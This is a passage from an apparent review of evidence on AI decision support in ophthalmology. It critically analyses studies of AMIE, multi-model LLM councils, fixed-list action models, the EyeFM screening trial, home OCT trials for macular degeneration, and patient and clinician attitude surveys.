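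AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 83.0% of cases, and the doctors did so in 83.7% before seeing its answer. The doctors' combined figure after seeing it is calculated from the results for each grade.

| | Right before AMIE | Right after AMIE | Changed their list of diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 90% | 89% | 28% |
| Fellows | 78% | 86% | 43% |
| Consultants | 83% | 87% | 26% |
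| All | 83.7% | 87.3% | 32.3% |

With AMIE's help, the doctors were more accurate than either they or AMIE had been alone, as in the study of CorneAI's real output. Overall, they made 11 more correct first choices in 300 readings. The correct diagnosis moved up the lists of fellows and consultants by a statistically significant amount, but the change for residents was not significant. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without AMIE, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look at the case.

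The residents had a surprisingly high starting score. Sevgi and colleagues suggest this may be because residents are closer to general, exam-style knowledge, while many fellows and consultants were working outside their subspecialty. If so, a senior doctor facing an unfamiliar condition may gain more from such a tool than a junior doctor would, though three doctors per grade is too small a sample to be confident of this.

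The claim that AMIE matched the doctors is also less certain than it looks. The paper gives a 95% interval of 78.7% to 87.0% for AMIE's accuracy, which is about the width expected from 300 independent answers, but AMIE gave only one answer for each of the 100 cases. An interval based on 100 answers would be roughly 74% to 89%.

Three doctors read each of the 17 cases in which AMIE's first choice was wrong. The main results do not show how often those doctors gave up a correct diagnosis, so the study does not establish how well they resisted bad advice. Agreement among the three doctors on the leading diagnosis rose from 66% to 77% of cases, but doctors who have just read the same text tend to converge whether or not it is right.

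### What the revised plans show

The doctors revised their management plans in 38.2% of cases. The researchers sorted the changes into eight categories, and a typical revised plan had changes in about three of them.

| Category | Share of revised plans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical and functional tests | 61.8% | Measuring corneal thickness when angle closure was a possibility |
| Imaging | 55.9% | "Orbital imaging" became an MRI of the brain and orbits with contrast |
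| Laboratory tests and biopsy | 51.0% | A blood test for suspected sarcoidosis |
| Medication | 43.1% | Named antibiotics, given hourly, for a corneal infection |
| Surgery and procedures | 38.2% | An anti-VEGF injection or a lumbar puncture |
| Referral | 38.2% | A neurologist or eye-cancer specialist |
| Patient education | 32.4% | Advice to stop smoking in thyroid eye disease |
| Social support | 5.9% | A peer support group |

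These shares refer to 102 revised plans, which is 34% of the 300 readings. The 38.2% figure would be correct if the total were 267. Each doctor read 33 or 34 cases, so the calculation may have left out one doctor's plans, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Nearly all the changes the paper describes add something or make something more specific. Some of these were probably improvements. A radiology department can do more with a request for a contrast MRI of the brain and orbits than with one for "orbital imaging".

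Other changes may only have added steps that the doctors already intended. Busy clinicians often write down only the immediate next step, and Sevgi and colleagues warn that seeing a comprehensive plan may have prompted doctors to fill in the rest. A comparison group asked to write a full plan without AI would show how much of the 38.2% this explains.

Some additions could have made care worse. An unnecessary lumbar puncture carries risks, and even a harmless test takes clinic time. In their feedback, doctors complained that AMIE listed too many tests and treatments, and they wanted it to separate essential tests from those that could wait.

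Nobody scored the revised plans, and the study did not measure whether they were better for patients. The doctors did score AMIE's own plans against the case authors' plans, without being told which was which. They judged AMIE's treatments appropriate and comprehensive in 82.3% of ratings, compared with 54.0% for the case authors' treatments. For investigations, the figures were 88.7% and 56.0%.

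The scoring favoured long lists because plans lost marks for omitting some or all treatments or investigations, but neither scale had an option for including too many. On overall appropriateness, where excess could count against a plan, AMIE's lead was smaller, at 84.7% against 74.4%. Consultants preferred the case author's answer in 64% of comparisons, while residents preferred AMIE's in 67%. The doctors had read AMIE's answers in the first part of the study, so some may have recognised the content.

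One doctor commented, "when the AI feels inappropriate, I start to doubt my own judgement." A clinician in that position has to decide whether to override the AI. Doubt is useful if it sends the doctor back to the patient's notes, but it can also lead the doctor to drop a correct plan. The study did not record which happened. Eight of the nine doctors said they would consistently feel comfortable considering AMIE's recommendations in a clinical discussion.

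Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed 12 of its authors. This version of AMIE used Gemini 1.5, an old model by 2026, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current systems are. Doctors may well still lengthen their plans after reading a longer one from a newer model.

### Several models deliberating

In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) gave the same 100 cases to 12 newer models in February and March 2026. They grouped the models into three "councils" of four: the leading commercial models, faster and cheaper commercial models, and open-source models.

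Each model first answered alone, giving one diagnosis, four alternatives and five management steps. All four models then ranked the anonymised answers, and one model, acting as chair, received the answers and rankings and wrote a single response. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded all the responses against the case authors' answers. A plan counted as complete if it covered every critical step in the case author's answer, and as harmful if following the response could plausibly hurt the patient.

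| | Complete plan, single models | Complete plan, council | Harmful, single models | Harmful, council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial | 64.8% | 80% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Fast commercial | 54.8% | 75% | 31.8% | 16% |
| Open-source | 45.2% | 65% | 38.5% | 22% |

Deliberation helped on average, but a strong model could do better alone. GPT-5.2 alone gave complete plans in 85% of cases and harmful responses in 9%, outperforming the fast council it belonged to on both measures. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the rates were 90% and 7%.

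A correct diagnosis did not guarantee a safe plan. The leading models gave the wrong diagnosis in 9.2% of responses, but 22.5% of their responses were harmful. At least 13 in every 100 responses therefore combined a correct diagnosis with a potentially harmful plan. A clinician who checks only the diagnosis would miss all of these.

The researchers divided the harms into commission, where the plan includes something unsafe, and omission, where it leaves out something necessary. Here the terms describe faults in the plan, not errors by a clinician who uses it. Recommending laser eye surgery for someone with keratoconus, a thinning of the cornea, is a harm of commission. Failing to recommend urgent steroids for suspected giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness, is a harm of omission.

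Omission alone accounted for 60.4% of the councils' harmful responses, compared with 44.5% for single models. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that deliberation may remove dangerous recommendations but sometimes also discard relevant points on which the models disagree. Their percentages give a different impression when converted into rates per 100 responses.

| Potential harm per 100 responses | Single models | Councils |
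|---|---|---|
| Omission only | 13.8 | 9.7 |
| Commission only | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Both | 10.2 | 3.3 |

Every kind of harm became less common, but commissions fell further than omissions, so omissions make up a larger share of what remains. A clinician reading a council's plan should probably worry more about missing steps than about wrong ones, partly because missing steps are harder to notice.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons. With a second grading model, o4-mini, the share of responses rated harmful rose from 22.5% to 33.2% for the leading models and from 10% to 19% for their council. The two graders agreed on a plan's completeness only 62.3% of the time. The five-step limit may also have caused some omissions, since AMIE used nine steps for the iris melanoma.

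The answer key is another weakness. One author wrote each reference answer and a senior colleague reviewed it. Doctors in the AMIE study judged the treatments in these same answers appropriate and comprehensive in only 54.0% of ratings. If the author and the model both left out a necessary treatment, the grader had no basis in the key for counting the omission. *VOLMO* (2026), which tests a model built for ophthalmology, used a more rigorous answer key for a smaller set of cases. Two senior ophthalmologists wrote the plans for its 40 test cases and discussed their differences until they agreed.

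### Right direction, wrong details

A language model can correctly advise treatment but propose the wrong one. *Comparison of Two AI Chatbots for Diagnosis and Providing Treatment Suggestions* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT o4-mini on retinopathy of prematurity, in which abnormal vessels grow in the retinas of premature babies. Gemini scored 93.6% and ChatGPT 90.7% for consistency with the reference answers on whether a baby needed treatment, but they scored 39.3% and 65.0%, respectively, on which treatment to give.

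Which model did better also depended on where in the retina the disease was. In the innermost zone, Gemini's recommendation matched the reference treatment every time, and ChatGPT's matched it a third of the time. In the next zone out, Gemini scored 32.8% and ChatGPT 68.0%. A doctor therefore could not have used overall accuracy to decide which model to trust for a particular baby.

A similar gap between simple and detailed choices appears in cataract surgery. In *Assessing GPT-4o in cataract surgery decision-making* (2026), experts judged the model's choice of lens implant appropriate in 37.84% of cases, compared with 72.14% for surgeons. The model's rate was 90.0% for ordinary single-focus lenses but 9.09% for lenses that focus at three distances and correct astigmatism.

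*Comparison Between Oculoplastic Surgeons and Two Large Language Models* found that GPT and Gemini agreed moderately well with surgeons on pattern recognition in thyroid eye disease, but answers varied widely on dose, frequency and injection site. The paper stresses that it measured agreement, not accuracy, and one surgeon's preferred dose is not necessarily wrong just because another surgeon would choose differently.

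Most of these models are out of date, so their scores show where errors tend to occur, but not how often current models make them. Newer models had not closed the gap between diagnosis and treatment by the spring. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tested models on tasks in electronic health records, mostly outside eye care, and found that treatment planning was consistently the hardest type of task. GPT-5.5 scored highest, and the best of the other models completed 23.5% of treatment-planning tasks, compared with 43.6% of diagnosis tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 46.3% of all tasks on a single attempt but only 28.0% on all three of three attempts, so a clinician who asks it the same question twice may get a good plan only once.

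Clinicians can miss a wrong detail in well-written text. Naleer and Naleer (2026), in *Large language models in ophthalmology*, describe a doctor in a busy glaucoma clinic who uses GPT-4 to draft a patient letter. The letter is fluent and kind, but it gives a treatment threshold two points below the one in national guidance, and the doctor sends it unchecked. They say that such failures already happen, but the example is an illustration and does not show how often.

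A similar error could occur in nAMD if a model confused the two doses of aflibercept. It could write a sensible-sounding plan to extend the treatment interval towards 24 weeks for a patient on the older dose, though the UK panels allow this only for the stronger one. The scan would not reveal the mistake, so the clinician would have to check the dose in the notes against the right guideline.

### Choosing from a fixed list

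One way to limit such errors is to stop the model from writing free text. *RetiJev* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to choose from a catalogue of 53 actions that an ophthalmologist had approved. Each model receives a patient description and a question, such as which investigation should come next, and assigns a probability to each option. Almost every question about the best action includes the option of leaving the decision to a clinician.

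The largest version chose the reference answer in 84.9% of decisions based on clinical rules absent from its training. A general-purpose language model and a commercial decision model each did so in 79.5%. Handing over the 20% of questions on which the largest version was least confident raised its accuracy on the rest to 92.1%. It would have been wrong on about 44% of the questions handed over, so its confidence was a useful guide to which cases needed a person.

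The researchers also allowed for more than one reasonable plan in the training data by marking actions as preferred, acceptable or inappropriate. With a single reference answer, an acceptable alternative can look like a mistake.

A model restricted to a list can't invent a drug or a threshold, but it can still choose the wrong option, and it can't propose anything not on the list. The evidence is also indirect, because language models wrote the patient descriptions and checked the answers against published articles, and no clinician verified the individual answers. According to the paper, RetiJev should not guide care without independent clinical validation.

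### Doctors using current models

A limited search in October 2026 found no study from that year in which ophthalmologists used a current model to choose treatments, with or without planted errors. In *Evolving Consultation*, Inooka, Ota and colleagues (2025) tested an older model, ChatGPT-4o, as an aid to ophthalmologists, but they used ten written scenarios and asked about diagnosis. The next section covers the randomised trial of EyeFM, an AI assistant built for eye care, along with other patient studies.

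Evidence from other specialties suggests that doctors do not automatically benefit from using a good model. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for second opinions from language models, summarises a randomised trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on management tasks than those without it. The doctors using GPT-4 also took longer, which would matter in a busy macular clinic, and they did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

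The closest evidence on planted errors in a language model's advice is still the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which altered suggestions made trained doctors' reasoning less accurate. An ophthalmic version would need errors of both commission and omission. Errors of commission are simple to plant, since researchers can add a contraindicated drug and count how many doctors prescribe it. For errors of omission, they would have to delete a necessary step and compare how many doctors restore it with how many include it when writing the plan unaided.

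## Prospective studies and trials with patients

In the experiments described so far, no patient's care depended on the clinician's answer. In a working clinic, researchers can record whether a decision changed after AI advice, whether the patient then had more or fewer injections, and whether the eye kept its vision. They can also count harms, such as an infection after an injection or a reactivation that nobody treated in time.

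The later outcomes matter more to patients but take longer to measure. A trial can record a changed treatment decision the same day, but the change may be for the worse. Fewer injections are a benefit only if vision does not get worse as a result, and vision varies so much between patients that a trial needs hundreds of them to rule out a small loss.

| Study | Design | Could the software affect care? | Outcomes |
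|---|---|---|---|
| EyeFM, an assistant for retinal screening | Randomised, 668 patients | Yes | Diagnosis, referral, whether patients followed advice |
| Specialists' review of stored home OCT scans | Retrospective, 29 patients | No | Hypothetical treatment decisions |
| First trial of treatment guided by home OCT | Before and after, 15 patients | Yes | Injections, visits, vision |
| Vienna-led trial of measured fluid | Randomised, 290 patients planned | Yes | Injections, with vision secondary |
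| HOME, a vision test used at home | Randomised, 1,520 patients | Yes | Vision lost by the time wet AMD was found |
| Protocol AO, home OCT | Randomised, 600 patients planned | Yes | Vision and injections over two years |

Of these, only the Vienna-led trial and Protocol AO randomise patients with nAMD to treatment guided by automated fluid measurement.

### Screening with EyeFM

EyeFM is an AI assistant trained on 14.5 million eye images of five types, plus examination notes and other clinical text. Wu, Qian and colleagues published a randomised trial of it in *Nature Medicine* in August 2025. The figures below are second-hand, mostly from *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a commentary without external peer review.

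The trial took place at one centre in China that screens people at high risk of retinal disease. Researchers randomly assigned half of the 16 ophthalmologists to work with EyeFM and half to give standard care without it. Experts determined the correct diagnosis for each patient.

| | With EyeFM | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Correct referral decision | 92% | 80% |
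| Patients followed advice on self-management | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Patients followed advice on referral | 33.7% | 20.2% |

The figures for referral decisions come from Trinoskey's Ohio State University news article, *Clinical trial shows “eye care copilot” can improve retinal disease diagnoses*. Trinoskey calls them a "referral rate", but Ashraf and colleagues describe an improvement in accuracy, which is more plausible than a centre referring 92% of the people it screened.

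The two accounts also differ on the participants. Trinoskey reports that the randomised trial included 44 ophthalmologists from four continents. Ashraf and colleagues report that the trial included 16, and that 44 ophthalmologists from six countries took part in a separate reader study. The smaller number fits a single-centre trial better.

With only eight doctors in each group, one or two weak ones could distort the comparison, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large. If all the doctors saw the same number of patients and six of the eight in the control group were as accurate as the EyeFM group, the other two would have been right only about 25% of the time. The improvement therefore looks real in this setting, and it amounts to one more correct diagnosis for every six people screened.

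Ashraf and colleagues do not list treatment decisions among the trial's outcomes. A person whose screening suggests wet AMD then sees a specialist, who decides whether and how often to inject, but the trial ended before that decision. It also did not assess long-term vision.

An analysis after the trial found that the ophthalmologists were better at confirming that an eye was normal, while EyeFM was better at finding abnormalities. This pattern resembles the retrospective comparisons with routine care, in which software mostly caught missed disease and clinicians raised fewer false alarms. The commentary does not report how often the doctors followed EyeFM when it was wrong.

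The results for patients' behaviour are harder to interpret. Doctors with EyeFM wrote more complete reports, which may have persuaded more patients to act. But if the last row of the table counts only patients whom a doctor advised to see a specialist, the two groups may not be comparable, because EyeFM changed who received that advice. Patients whose disease was correctly identified may have had symptoms and so been more willing to go. Even with EyeFM, about two-thirds of patients did not follow referral advice.

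The ACCESS trial of autonomous screening in young people with diabetes has a similar difficulty. According to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, 16 of the 25 participants whom the software flagged for diabetic eye disease (64%) saw an eye professional within six months, compared with 18 participants (22%) in the control group. The 64% covers only people who had been told that something might be wrong, while the 22% appears to cover the whole control group.

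None of the 18 control participants who attended had diabetic eye disease, so the software probably directed visits towards people more likely to need them. It also sent some people unnecessarily, since its specificity was 78.9% when judged against a retina specialist's review.

### Treatment decisions from home scans

Patients with nAMD use Scanly, a home OCT scanner, to scan their own eyes almost daily, and software plots the volume of fluid over time. Heier and colleagues used stored scans from 29 patients to study how this information might change treatment decisions. The patients' own doctors had treated them without seeing the home data.

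Fifteen retina specialists each reviewed ten series of scans and decided whether and when they would have injected. Every series ended on the day of the patient's real injection, but the specialists did not know this. In 64 of the 150 reviews (42.7%), the specialist would not have injected at any point in the series. In 85 of the other 86, the specialist would have injected earlier than the patient's doctor did. The average difference was ten days.

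A specialist counts as withholding treatment whether they would have waited three more days or three months, so 42.7% is not necessarily the share of injections that patients could have skipped. The paper's cost estimate, which suggests that the US health system might save more than $1 billion a year, assumes that it is.

The stretches lasted 45 days on average. Giving 86 injections ten days earlier removes about 860 days of waiting. The 64 postponed injections would have to come an average of 13 days later to keep the average interval unchanged. The data stop at the actual injection, so they can't show whether the delays would have been that long.

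The design also exaggerates disagreement with routine care. The specialists' decisions differed from the treating doctors' in 149 of the 150 reviews, but choosing any day other than the last counted as a difference. The specialists also had no record of changes in vision and no full treatment history.

Their disagreement with one another is more informative. When all 15 reviewed the same period, nine would not have treated the patient, while six would have injected, on average 13 days before the actual date. They all had the same scans and software measurements, so better measurement alone did not settle the decision.

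On average, the specialists opened only 42% of the scans when making these decisions. For the rest, they presumably relied on the software's plot of fluid volume. This saves time, but a clinician who doesn't open the scan can miss an error that would have been obvious on it, as many of the Newcastle errors were. Notal Vision, which makes the scanner, paid for the study and took part in designing it, analysing the results and approving the manuscript.

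In *Home OCT Monitoring as a Safety Net for Early Detection*, Sambhara, Abbey and Eichenbaum (2026) added 180 patients to these same 29, again using scans that the treating doctors had not seen. They examined 185 intervals between clinic visits. In 121 of them (65%), the software found fluid that was still present at the next visit and had been there for an average of 32 days.

The data do not establish the paper's conclusion that many such patients are effectively undertreated. The 65% includes persistent fluid as well as new fluid, and the UK panel described earlier accepts some stable subretinal fluid. Clinicians using treat-and-extend also find the longest safe interval partly by lengthening it until some fluid returns. Sambhara and colleagues acknowledge that the visual significance of the fluid they measured is unknown.

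Their figures on how quickly fluid returns make a better case for frequent scans. Once fluid reappeared, it grew by an average of 4.4 nanolitres a day (range 0.4 to 42). A dry retina would accumulate 10 nanolitres in just over two days at the average rate, but in 25 days at the slowest. An alert can distinguish these two eyes when a clinic scan every ten weeks can't, but it helps only if the clinic has an appointment available at short notice.

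Patients also have to be willing and able to use the scanner. In one of the two studies that supplied Heier's data, only 14 of 40 eligible patients started scanning. The others declined mainly because of travel and poor mobile reception. Everyone who started in either study completed the follow-up, but this is weak evidence of how well the patients who never started would have adhered.

These analyses describe what doctors might have done. RAZORBILL and the Munich before-and-after study instead concern decisions made with AI's help. In RAZORBILL, that help is AI-enhanced scans of patients with nAMD. Such studies can show whether decisions change, but researchers would also have to follow the patients afterwards to show an effect on vision.

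The evidence on home OCT for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina in people with diabetes, concerns measurement. *Home Monitoring for the Management of Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (Busquets, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that followed 13 patients for six months. Retinal thickness measured at home correlated strongly with thickness measured in the clinic. This correlation is a necessary first step, but it doesn't show that anyone received better treatment.

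### Fewer injections in a 15-patient trial

In 2024, Nancy Holekamp and colleagues published the first trial in which doctors used home OCT to manage nAMD. The available figures are again second-hand, from company announcements and the review by Busquets and colleagues. Three of the review's seven authors work for Notal Vision.

Eyes On Eyecare's *Prospective trial shows impact of Home OCT guided wet AMD patient management* describes a trial of 21 eyes in 15 patients from three American practices. The doctors set a fluid volume and a time limit for each patient. When either was reached, a notification prompted the doctor to look at the report and decide whether the patient needed to come in.

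According to Modern Optometry, the average interval between injections rose from 8 to 15.3 weeks over six months. This matches the 48% reduction in treatment that Busquets and colleagues report. Average vision remained stable.

This is the only completed study here in which patients with nAMD received fewer injections after their doctors began using AI measurements. It is weak evidence that the measurements caused the reduction, because it compared the patients' care with their own earlier care, going back to diagnosis or two years, whichever was shorter. For anyone diagnosed within those two years, the earlier period would include the frequent injections at the start of treatment. The 81-year-old patient's treatment interval also rose from four weeks to ten, without a home scanner.

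The trial changed the treatment schedule as well as the information available to the doctors. With home monitoring, the doctor can wait to inject until there is enough fluid to warrant it, which is closer to as-needed treatment than to treat-and-extend. Heier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which patients without home scanners received 1.8 fewer injections with as-needed treatment than with treat-and-extend. Vision was numerically better with treat-and-extend, but the difference was not statistically significant.

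Six months is also a short time to measure 15-week intervals, since most eyes would have completed only one. The evidence on safety is even weaker, because even if none of the 15 patients had lost vision, the true rate of vision loss could still be almost one in five.

### The Vienna-led trial of measured fluid

A randomised trial can avoid the problem of using patients' earlier care as the control. *Personalized treatment supported by automated quantitative fluid analysis* (Coulibaly, Sacu and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of a phase III trial at nine centres in Austria, France, Switzerland and Italy. The plan was to enrol 290 patients with active nAMD and see them every month for a year.

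Every patient receives an injection at the first visit. The two groups then follow different rules for as-needed injections, both based on fluid in the central millimetre of the retina.

| | AI measurement | Conventional assessment |
|---|---|---|
| First two monthly visits | Inject if intraretinal or subretinal fluid exceeds 10 nl | Inject if the doctor sees any fluid |
| Later visits, if fluid was below 10 nl | Inject if either type rises above 10 nl | Inject if the doctor sees any fluid |
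| Later visits, if fluid stayed above 10 nl | Inject if either type grows by more than 50% from an early reference visit | Inject if the doctor sees any fluid |

In both groups, new bleeding or a loss of at least five letters that the doctor attributes to the disease also justifies an injection. If the 81-year-old were in this trial with 3 nanolitres of subretinal fluid and stable vision, they would qualify for an injection under the conventional rule but not under the AI rule.

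The Vienna threshold of 10 nanolitres is higher than the English study's thresholds of 1 and 2, but it is still a small amount. Spread evenly over a circle 1 millimetre across, it would form a layer about 13 micrometres deep, although real fluid collects in deeper pockets. The English thresholds also refer to growth between visits, while the Vienna threshold refers mostly to the total present.

The main outcome is the number of injections in a year. Coulibaly and colleagues expected at least 8.5 in the conventional group and sized the trial to detect a 10% reduction, or 0.85 injections per patient.

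A reduction in injections would not by itself show that AI measurement was responsible, because the groups differ both in how the fluid is measured and in how much of it the doctor tolerates. In the FLUID trial, which did not use AI, doctors who tolerated some subretinal fluid gave about 7% fewer injections over two years. To separate the two effects, the Vienna trial would need a third group in which doctors judged the fluid by eye but tolerated small amounts of it.

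The conventional rule is also stricter than the UK guidance on stable subretinal fluid. A clinic that already follows that guidance would therefore probably save fewer injections by switching to the AI rule than the trial's conventional group would.

Vision is a secondary outcome, and the protocol sets no margin for how much worse it could acceptably be in the AI group. If changes in vision have a standard deviation of 12 letters, 130 patients per group would give a 95% confidence interval of about three letters either side of the measured difference. That could rule out an average loss of five letters but might miss a serious loss in a few eyes.

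The researchers added a safeguard for some of the eyes most at risk. Patients in the AI group whose intraretinal fluid rises intermittently in the first two months receive monthly injections for the rest of the study. Those with persistent subretinal fluid that increases substantially also move to a fixed schedule. These rules protect patients, but the result will reflect a mixture of AI-guided and fixed treatment.

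The doctor makes the final decision in both groups and must record the reason for departing from the protocol. Those records could be as useful as the injection count, because they could show how often doctors overrode the AI rule, which facts led them to do so, and what happened to the eyes afterwards. But simply comparing overridden with accepted advice would be misleading, because doctors are likely to override it in the more difficult cases.

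### Vision and rare harms

The HOME trial comes closest to providing randomised evidence that an automated alert can preserve vision in AMD. As Busquets and colleagues describe it, the trial enrolled 1,520 people with intermediate dry AMD, who were at risk of developing the wet form. About half used ForeseeHome, a home device that tests for distortion in central vision and uses machine learning to score the answers. The monitoring committee stopped the trial early because the device led to wet AMD being diagnosed earlier, when patients had lost less vision.

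The alert prompted only an examination, and a doctor still had to confirm the disease before treating it. The trial therefore supports responding promptly to an alert, but it doesn't show that a doctor should give an injection because of one.

Later data also suggest that doctors should keep a close watch on an eye after an alert, even if the examination finds nothing. Among eyes with such apparent false alarms, 10% developed wet AMD within two years if the other eye had intermediate AMD, and 43% if the other eye already had wet AMD. Disease in the other eye raises the risk anyway, so these figures don't show how much the alert itself adds.

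Protocol AO is the main test of treatment guided by home OCT. All its patients receive faricimab. They are randomly assigned either to treat-and-extend or to injections guided by home scans, according to *DRCR AO* (2024), a page from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, one of the trial sites. The trial tests whether home guidance leads to better vision, fewer injections, or both over 104 weeks.

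Unlike the 15-patient trial, this design has a randomised control group and includes only newly diagnosed patients. However, the home group has far more frequent scans, automated measurement and a different injection schedule, so a better result would support the whole strategy without showing how much the AI contributed. A mixed result could also be hard to use. For example, if patients in the home group had three fewer injections but lost two more letters, whether the strategy was better would depend on how they weighed the burden of treatment against the loss of vision.

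*Home OCT-Guided Treatment Versus Treat and Extend*, a copy of the trial's registry entry last updated in May 2026, lists the study as still recruiting and gives July 2027 as the expected completion date for its main results. The recruiting status and the date cannot both be right if every patient is followed for 104 weeks, because someone who joined in May 2026 would not finish until May 2028. Busquets and colleagues expect results in 2028, which looks like the earliest realistic date.

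Even 600 patients are too few to measure rare harms directly. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 300 patients in the home group avoids four injections over two years, and that one injection in 2,000 causes a serious infection. Avoiding those 1,200 injections would prevent an average of 0.6 infections, a difference too small to detect. Researchers would have to estimate the reduction in infections from the number of injections avoided and the known risk per injection.

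The trial could miss a rare software failure in the same way. If one patient in 500 lost sight because the software repeatedly underestimated fluid, a group of 300 would more likely than not include no such case. Detecting the failure would probably require following thousands of patients who use the scanner in ordinary care.

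## Interviews, surveys and the effects of long use

Whether a macular clinic can make good use of AI advice depends partly on what its patients and staff will accept. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking them, usually before they have used such a tool, so the answers reflect expectations and can't show how clinicians change after months of use. The little evidence on that change comes from outside eye care.

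### Interviews at a macular service

Hogg, Brittain and colleagues (2024) interviewed 36 people for *Intervention design for artificial intelligence-enabled macular service implementation*, part of the project that compared software with routine care in England. The study centred on a Newcastle hospital that gives about 16,000 injections a year for macular disease. Thirteen participants were clinicians, six patients, five managers and two carers. The other ten worked in industry, charities, regulation, policy or the bodies that pay for NHS care.

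Most participants would eventually let software make some monitoring decisions by itself, if they saw good evidence that it was reliable. But they wanted a specialist to diagnose the condition and start treatment. Patients were willing to give up most of their consultations if clinicians explained the arrangement and remained available. Most patients wanted a consultant to stay in overall charge, but none insisted that an ophthalmologist explain the AI's output.

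The researchers used these answers to design a service in which a clinician starts treatment in person and the AI then helps schedule injections for a year at a time. Hospital photographers would run the software. Participants generally assumed that the AI would save time only if it decided some cases on its own, which current approvals for these products do not allow.

One patient with a scientific background wanted to see that the AI's decisions on their own earlier scans matched their clinician's before letting it decide the next two or three treatments. Even a good tool would probably fail this test. In the English data, the AI and the clinic agreed at 351 of 521 visits (67%). At that rate, the chance of perfect agreement over ten independent visits is about 2%. When the two disagreed, the reading centre sided with the AI about twice as often as with the clinic, so the patient might reject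 the software for detecting disease that the clinic had missed.

None of the participants had experienced an AI-enabled macular service. Many confused different uses of AI, and ideas from science fiction kept coming up even after the interviewer had explained the technology. Some may therefore have approved of or feared a tool very different from the one being discussed.

The patients who agreed to talk may also differ from those who did not. Fourteen of the 20 invited patients declined or could not find time, and all six who took part were White British. Recruitment was similarly selective in an Australian study, *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, whose researchers emailed 147 potential participants and recruited 37 people. Interviews like these help identify reasons and practical obstacles, but a sample of 36 people chosen for their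 different roles can't show what proportion of patients would accept a tool.

### What patients with macular disease ranked highest

Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions being made…*, asked a larger group about retreatment, the decision that matters most in nAMD. They recruited participants through the newsletter of the Macular Society, a British charity. They used conjoint analysis, in which people rank complete packages instead of rating each feature separately, so they have to trade one feature for another.

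The Ophthalmologist's *AI in Retina* (2026) reports that each package specified whether a human or AI read the scan first, whether a human, AI or nobody checked the reading, how often the result was wrong (5%, 10% or 20%), and whether it took one, two or four days. Of the newsletter's 82,000 subscribers, 374 responded and 181 finished the ranking, including about 78 with wet AMD.

The error rate accounted for 34.4% of the importance participants gave to the four features, and the second check for 33.6%. Participants had no meaningful preference for a human or an AI as the first reader. A recurring suggestion in the free comments was that a human supported by AI should make the final decision.

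Importance scores depend on the options offered. Conjoint analysis normally calculates them from the difference between a feature's best and worst levels, so the error rate would probably have mattered less if the options had been 5%, 6% and 7%. The error rates offered were also optimistic. The reading centre judged the English software wrong at 19% of visits and the clinics wrong at 30%, so neither would have met a patient's limit of 5%.

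A single error rate also does not distinguish needless injections from missed reactivations. People who worry most about undertreatment, as the English study's patient advisers did, might accept a 20% error rate if nearly all the errors were early injections. The survey suggests that many patients care more about accuracy and checking than about who reads the scan first. However, more than half of the respondents did not finish it, and people with poor sight may have found the ranking especially difficult.

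### Choosing between a doctor and an AI on paper

The 2026 survey *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, by Yousef and colleagues in Jordan, collected answers from 353 medical students and 172 ophthalmologists. 80% of the students and 72% of the ophthalmologists thought human expertise was more reliable than AI for diagnosis. Just over half of each group expected AI-assisted surgery to give better results than manual surgery.

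The survey also asked what respondents would do if a doctor and an AI disagreed about refractive surgery, an operation to correct eyesight. If the doctor recommended surgery and the AI advised against it, 77% said they would follow the AI. In the reverse case, 91% said they would follow the doctor.

Yousef and colleagues suggest that people trust AI as a safeguard against risk but want humans to approve risky procedures. A simpler explanation is that most respondents chose against surgery, whether that advice came from the AI or a human. Refractive surgery is usually optional, so patients lose little by declining it.

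In nAMD, the cautious choice is usually to treat sooner. If the respondents applied the same caution, they would shorten the treatment interval whenever either the clinician or the AI classified the eye as active. The four-cell table showed that this policy makes much more sense when only the AI classifies the eye as active than when only the clinician does.

The sample came from mailing lists and professional networks, and only 34% of the ophthalmologists reported any experience with AI. The paper lists 35 of the 172 ophthalmologists as over 80, which is almost certainly a mistake, so small differences in its tables deserve little weight.

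Answers like these don't show how often doctors rely on AI. When asked to choose, 94% of the ophthalmologists described AI as a supportive tool and 6% said they would rely on it. A doctor can sincerely give the first answer and still be misled, since being misled probably feels much like being supported. When readers in the ReVision experiment saw a wrong suggestion, they dropped a correct diagnosis about a third of the time.

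### How a doctor's use of AI affects patients' trust

Patients may also trust a decision less because AI contributed to it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments, in which 489 and then 570 people in Germany imagined themselves as patients in four eye consultations. The consultations covered diabetic screening, a retinal detachment, glaucoma follow-up and the prediction of disease risk from eye images.

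Each participant read all four scenarios, and the doctor's use of AI was the same in each. The doctor used no AI, AI that only highlighted features in the images ("descriptive"), or AI that also suggested a diagnosis ("diagnostic"). In the second experiment, the doctor either looked at the AI's output alongside the images or formed an opinion first. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7, and these are the averages from that experiment:

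| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive, alongside the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Descriptive, after the doctor's own opinion | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic, alongside the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Diagnostic, after the doctor's own opinion | 5.35 | 5.67 |

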